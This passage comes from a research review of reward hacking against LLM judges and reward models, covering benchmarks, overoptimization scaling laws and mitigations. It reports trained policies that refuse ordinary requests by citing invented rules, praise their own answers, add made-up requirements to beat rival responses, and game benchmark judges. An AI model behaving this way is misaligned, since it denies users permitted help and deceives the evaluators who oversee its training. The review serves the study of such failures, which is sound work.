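| Tripathi and colleagues, rewritten losers | Apparently rounded | Not a flip |
| Jeong and colleagues, LLMBar and RewardBench | Weighted mean | Almost never happens |
| Jeong and colleagues, MT-Bench | Printed score | Correct only if people also called it a tie |
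| *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* | Separate scores | Correct |

A judge that gave every response a 5 would never flip its verdict and would pass the equal-quality test, but it would be useless for selection or training. A robustness result therefore means little unless the study also reports how often the same judge, on the same scale, picks the better of two responses that differ in quality but not in style.

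### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so a second response can't affect the score. But because the scores are continuous rather than rounded, even a slight preference for style affects them.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight of these models on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs. Each pair contains a sound response and a "hacked" one with a flaw that a reward model might miss or even reward. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the sound responses, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar.

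The table shows how often each model scored the sound response higher, both on average and in its worst category out of 13. Ties count as failures, though continuous scores rarely tie. The last column comes from the chat questions in RM-Bench's Hard split, which pairs a correct response with a wrong one that is longer or more heavily formatted (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

| Scalar reward model | RewardHackBench average | Worst category | RM-Bench Hard, chat |
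|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| InternLM2-reward, 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | 24.3% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 31.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | 32.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 20.7% |
| InternLM2-reward, 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | 29.2% |

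Five of the eight models fell below 50% in at least one category. The lowest result, 21.4%, came from pairs in which the hacked response left out appropriate caveats. Omitting caveats is similar to the assertive tone in Tripathi's tests, but here it also made the advice worse. Other categories have less to do with style. For example, a model that misses a gap in a legal argument may not understand the argument.

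RM-Bench's Hard split isolates style better, and on that split seven of the eight models preferred the wrong response on most chat questions. Length and formatting can therefore still sway a judge that scores responses separately.

RewardHackBench also includes the 319 deceptive pairs that Jeong and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are comparable. Across the relevant categories combined, the accuracy of scalar models ranges from 48.9% for RM-Mistral to 88.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, which is about the same as GPT-4o's 87.8% with ratings. This gap is more than twice the largest gap between formats that Jeong and colleagues found for GPT models. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of format, although some developers may have tuned their models for these pairs, which are part of RewardBench.

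Large judges that reason in writing also have an advantage on RM-Bench. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model, scored 95.1% on RewardBench but only 70.9% on RM-Bench, where it trailed the reasoning judges.

Scalar models can also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how typical each response was of a given language model's writing and compared this with the response's reward. Typicality explained about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for some models.

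Liu, Bo and colleagues propose a repair that requires no retraining. A scalar model's final layer computes the reward as w · h, where h is the model's internal state and w is a list of weights. They take pairs in which the model preferred the hacked response and average the difference between the two internal states, which gives a direction associated with each kind of hack. They then remove the part of w that lies along those directions:

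w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects onto the hacking directions and α sets the strength of the edit. In the categories chosen for repair, the edited models preferred the sound response 21.1 percentage points more often on average. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose for seven of the eight models, though it sometimes fell in particular subjects. GRM-Llama-3.2's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths.

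## What happens when a policy trains against each judge

A benchmark can show that a judge favors long or confidently worded responses, but not whether a policy will learn to exploit that bias. To test this, researchers have to train a policy against the judge and measure the quality of the policy's responses in some other way.

### A stand-in for true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that many later studies use. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as true quality. The experiment has four steps:

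1. The large model, or gold-standard judge, picks the better response in many pairs.
2. A smaller judge trains on those choices.
3. A policy trains against the smaller judge and never receives the gold-standard scores.
4. At intervals, both judges score the policy's responses.

While the policy improves, the training judge's score and the gold-standard score both rise. Once the policy starts to hack the training judge, that judge's score keeps rising but the gold-standard score falls.

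The gold-standard judge had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs, and the training judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold-standard score rose and then fell under both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using d for the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point:

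best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how fast hacking erodes the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger judges and more training data led to higher gold-standard scores. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold-standard score as stopping training early.

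Those models are tiny by today's standards, so the fitted values are mainly of historical interest, but one argument in the paper still applies. If a judge's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the gold-standard score would rise more slowly than the training judge's score but never fall. A fall therefore suggests that the judge consistently overrates certain kinds of response, or that it makes rare but very large errors.

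Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, curves of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. Those experiments used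 best-of-n selection and a related way of reweighting responses, so they don't show how GRPO would behave.

### Direct and reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues applied the gold-standard design to pointwise and pairwise judges, with and without written reasoning. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They used its judgments to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but limited the reasoning judges to 8 billion because of the cost.

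They then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. The gold-standard judge rated the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The pointwise rewards were probability-weighted means, so ties between printed scores can't explain the results.

Every policy trained against a direct pointwise judge ended up hacking it severely. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their gold-standard scores fell. With a larger judge, the gold-standard score began to fall later and usually peaked higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

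When policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The change in pace suggested that the policies had discovered something new.

Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses and found that the Llama policy had learned to deceive both judges. It consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with rules it had invented, and added text praising its own answer. The gold-standard judge's prompt already included rules against manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

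The same policy also gamed GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard.

Gao and colleagues' design detects hacking only when the gold-standard judge does not reward it too. Here the two scores rose together because both judges overrated the same responses.

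### Why accuracy didn't predict the outcome

Liu, Yu and colleagues also varied how they built the pointwise judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set and what happened when policies trained against it. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Pointwise judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
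| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Became very high |

The distilled judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The other reasoning judges learned only from its scores. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds differed by less than a point in agreement with the gold-standard judge but led to opposite results. The direct judge that was given rubrics, which the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt, had the highest agreement of all, but policies still hacked it.

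Longer reasoning by the judge also led to higher gold-standard scores for the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on short, medium and long reasoning, averaging about 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies hacked the short-reasoning judge more severely than the medium one, and the long-reasoning judge led to the highest scores. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

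Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. But a judge that learns to reason like the gold-standard judge may also learn its weaknesses. A policy that learns to deceive the trained judge would then probably deceive the gold-standard judge too. The results fit this explanation, although GPT-4.1 shared at least some of the weakness and was not part of the training.

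### The same test with pairwise judges

The pairwise results followed the same pattern. With Qwen3 8B as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, training against the direct judge led to severe hacking, while training against the reasoning judge led to high gold-standard scores. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the direct judge did on 90.0%. Because pairwise training took about six times as long, Liu, Yu and colleagues tried only one size of judge and one policy.

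The policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge was deceptive too. It praised its own responses, and it also added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, which made the competing response look incomplete. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

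The policy trained with a pairwise judge scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard, far above the 39.1% for the policy trained with a pointwise judge. Arena-Hard also compares responses in pairs, so a trick learned from a pairwise judge may work especially well there. But the pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the pointwise judge had 4 billion, so the difference may not come from the format. Within each format, the most important factor was whether the judge had learned to reason from the gold-standard judge.

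### Checking the judge against an answer key

An answer key is a safer standard than a second language model because the policy's responses can't influence it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used one to study direct pointwise judges on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each judge read one solution and answered yes or no when asked if it was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured yes over no.

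The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The second column gives the share of wrong solutions that each judge accepted before training and in steps 101 to 150. Wang set the thresholds so that each judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted | Policy's accuracy on new problems, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
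| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Within a model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely in how easily they were fooled, so if a study uses a different judge model for each format, a difference between the models could look like an effect of format.

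The flat accuracy under Qwen2.5 7B isn't clear evidence against that judge, because rewarding the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the answer key didn't detectably raise its accuracy either. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gives a better test, because training with the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. None of the judges produced a detectable gain in that policy.

Policies can also hack a judge that reasons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge reasoned about each solution before voting on whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of eight votes. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. Unlike the judges in the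 gold-standard study, this judge had no extra training for the task.

Accuracy held up much better when the judge also read a short critique from a second copy of the policy, trained to argue against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained with the answer key. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and led the judge to reject almost every solution.

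Kenton and colleagues also directly tested the effect of format, in an experiment they describe as preliminary. They used the same judge to compare solutions in pairs and to assess them individually, and reduced the individual votes from eight to seven so that both formats used the same number of judgements. The policy hacked the pairwise judge faster than the one assessing solutions individually.

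One possible reason is that a comparison doesn't show whether either solution is correct. If every solution in a group is wrong, a pointwise judge can reject them all, and the policy has nothing to learn from the group. A pairwise judge that must name winners gives the highest reward to the most convincing wrong solution. This problem may matter less in creative writing, where there is no single correct answer.

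### Writing-Zero and the random reference

The best-known evidence for pairwise comparison comes from *Writing-Zero*, by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025). They used a pairwise generative judge to train Qwen3-32B-Base to write, mostly in Chinese. As a baseline, they trained the same base model with a scalar reward model and ordinary GRPO.

Their training method, bootstrapped relative policy optimization, works as follows:

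1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, for example 16.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge writes a critique comparing each response with the reference, then scores both from 0 to 10.
4. A response that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of +1. Any other response gets −1, even if it ties.

The algorithm uses these values without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. Because the reference comes from the current group, it improves as the policy does. The algorithm discards groups in which the reference is so strong or so weak that nearly every response gets the same advantage. With groups of 16, it keeps only those in which between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference. Even with a perfect judge, this would discard 7 of every 16 groups.

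The table also includes a model that had only supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The explanations in the second row are passages where a model justifies or praises its own response.

| | Scalar judge, GRPO | Pairwise judge, random reference | Supervised fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 | 1,251 |
| Average length of explanations | 417 | 58 | 125 |
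| WritingBench score | 8.87 | 8.29 | 8.56 |
| Score on the team's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 | 3.31 |

The policy trained with the scalar judge wrote about seven times as much self-justification as the one trained with the pairwise judge. The extra self-justification accounts for 359 of the 580 units of difference in length. Some of the scalar-trained policy's responses had also become unreadable, yet it had the highest score on WritingBench. The decline in quality did show up in the team's own test, which was scored by a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

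The scalar judge was still more accurate than the pairwise judge on fixed pairs. On cultural and creative writing, for instance, it chose the preferred response 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. As with the direct judge that used rubrics, higher accuracy on a fixed test didn't prevent hacking.

The advantage of the pairwise method was much smaller when training began from a fine-tuned model. On the team's own test, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 3.93 and the one trained with the scalar judge scored 3.69. People compared the two policies on 166 prompts and preferred the pairwise one on 28, the scalar one on 18, and neither on 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance.

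Jia and colleagues changed too many things at once to show that comparison caused the improvement. Their pairwise judge wrote critiques and was trained on about 10,000 selected writing pairs, while their scalar judge wrote no critiques and was trained on about 200,000 pairs of all kinds. The training algorithms also differed. Any of these differences could have reduced the self-justification, as could the fixed advantages of +1 and −1, which give a response no extra credit for beating the reference by a wide margin.

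In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite *Writing-Zero* among their reasons for using comparison, and state that comparison reduces biases such as a preference for long responses. Their method also compares each response with a random member of its group, giving 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss. But they subtract up to 5 points from short-form pieces that run too long, because they had found that policies tend to become wordy. With a penalty that large, their results can't show whether comparison alone controls length.

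### What each study changed

A study can isolate the effect of comparing responses only if the judge's format is the main thing that changes. The table lists what differed between the judges or training runs in each study.

| Study and contrast | Responses seen at once | Written reasoning | Judge size | Training algorithm | Does it test format? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues, direct or reasoning | Same | Changed | Same at 4B and 8B | Same | No, it tests reasoning |
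| Liu, Yu and colleagues, pointwise or pairwise | Changed | Same | Same at 8B | Same | Partly |
| Kenton and colleagues, pointwise or pairwise | Changed | Same | Same | Same | Yes, on maths |
| Jia and colleagues, scalar or pairwise | Changed | Changed | Unclear | Changed | No |
| Wang, different judges | Same | Same | Changed | Same | No, it tests the judge model |

The two studies that come closest to isolating the effect of format don't show that comparison prevents hacking. In the gold-standard study, direct judges failed in both formats, though the pairwise results come from a single policy. The study reports pointwise results as ratings and pairwise results as win rates against GPT-4o, so it doesn't show which format failed sooner. In the maths study, comparison did worse. *Writing-Zero* is good evidence that a whole training system can reduce self-justification, but not that the second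 response caused the reduction.

The comparison between direct and reasoning judges is also confounded, because the direct judges learned only from the gold-standard judge's scores, while the successful reasoning judges also learned from its reasoning. The reasoning judges that learned only from scores failed like the direct ones, so writing out reasoning wasn't enough by itself.

### Keeping the scalar score

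Some researchers keep the scalar reward model and try to make it harder to hack. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one model to output both a scalar score, learned from pairwise comparisons, and separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The training loss adds the squared error of those ratings to the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

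The model computes the attribute ratings and the scalar score from the same internal representation of the response, so learning to predict the attributes also changes the information available for the scalar score. After training, a developer can discard the attribute ratings and use the scalar score alone, with no extra computation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold-standard judge. With an ordinary scalar model, the gold-standard score rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. With joint training, it rose throughout the range they tested, both during reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses, though a gap between the two judges' scores could remain.

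Controlling for length alone was less effective. When the policy trained against a reward model that separated length from quality, gold-standard scores fell if the prompts differed from the reward model's training data. The need for a defence also depended on the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and similarly unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary method showed no clear hacking, although joint training still produced higher gold-standard scores. All these experiments are small, and the gold-standard judge was another reward model, which may share some biases with the ones being tested.

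Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the scalar model as it is and add penalties during training. Their method, Dynalize, has a large language model read 32 recent responses every five steps and look for suspicious habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes:

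reward = scalar score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on counselling and creative writing, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

| | Best score during training | Score at step 200 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, scalar model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
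| Creative writing, scalar model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties raised the best score on both tasks and removed about 60% of the later decline. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured responses that avoided the habits it had proposed penalising. But when Kimi-K3 judged the same benchmark, the policy with penalties still finished well ahead of the policy without them, at 4.06 compared with 3.54.

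The hacks were often crude. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation can amplify small score gaps, but Baldo and colleagues don't do this, so it can't explain the hacks.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the policy's responses. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as quickly as before until a penalty covered them. The method also needs a language model to check every response, which uses up some of the compute that a scalar model saves.

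Correcting the reward model itself was less successful. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 extra pairs, each contrasting a good response with one that showed the habits they had found. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy hacked it again, mostly with different habits.
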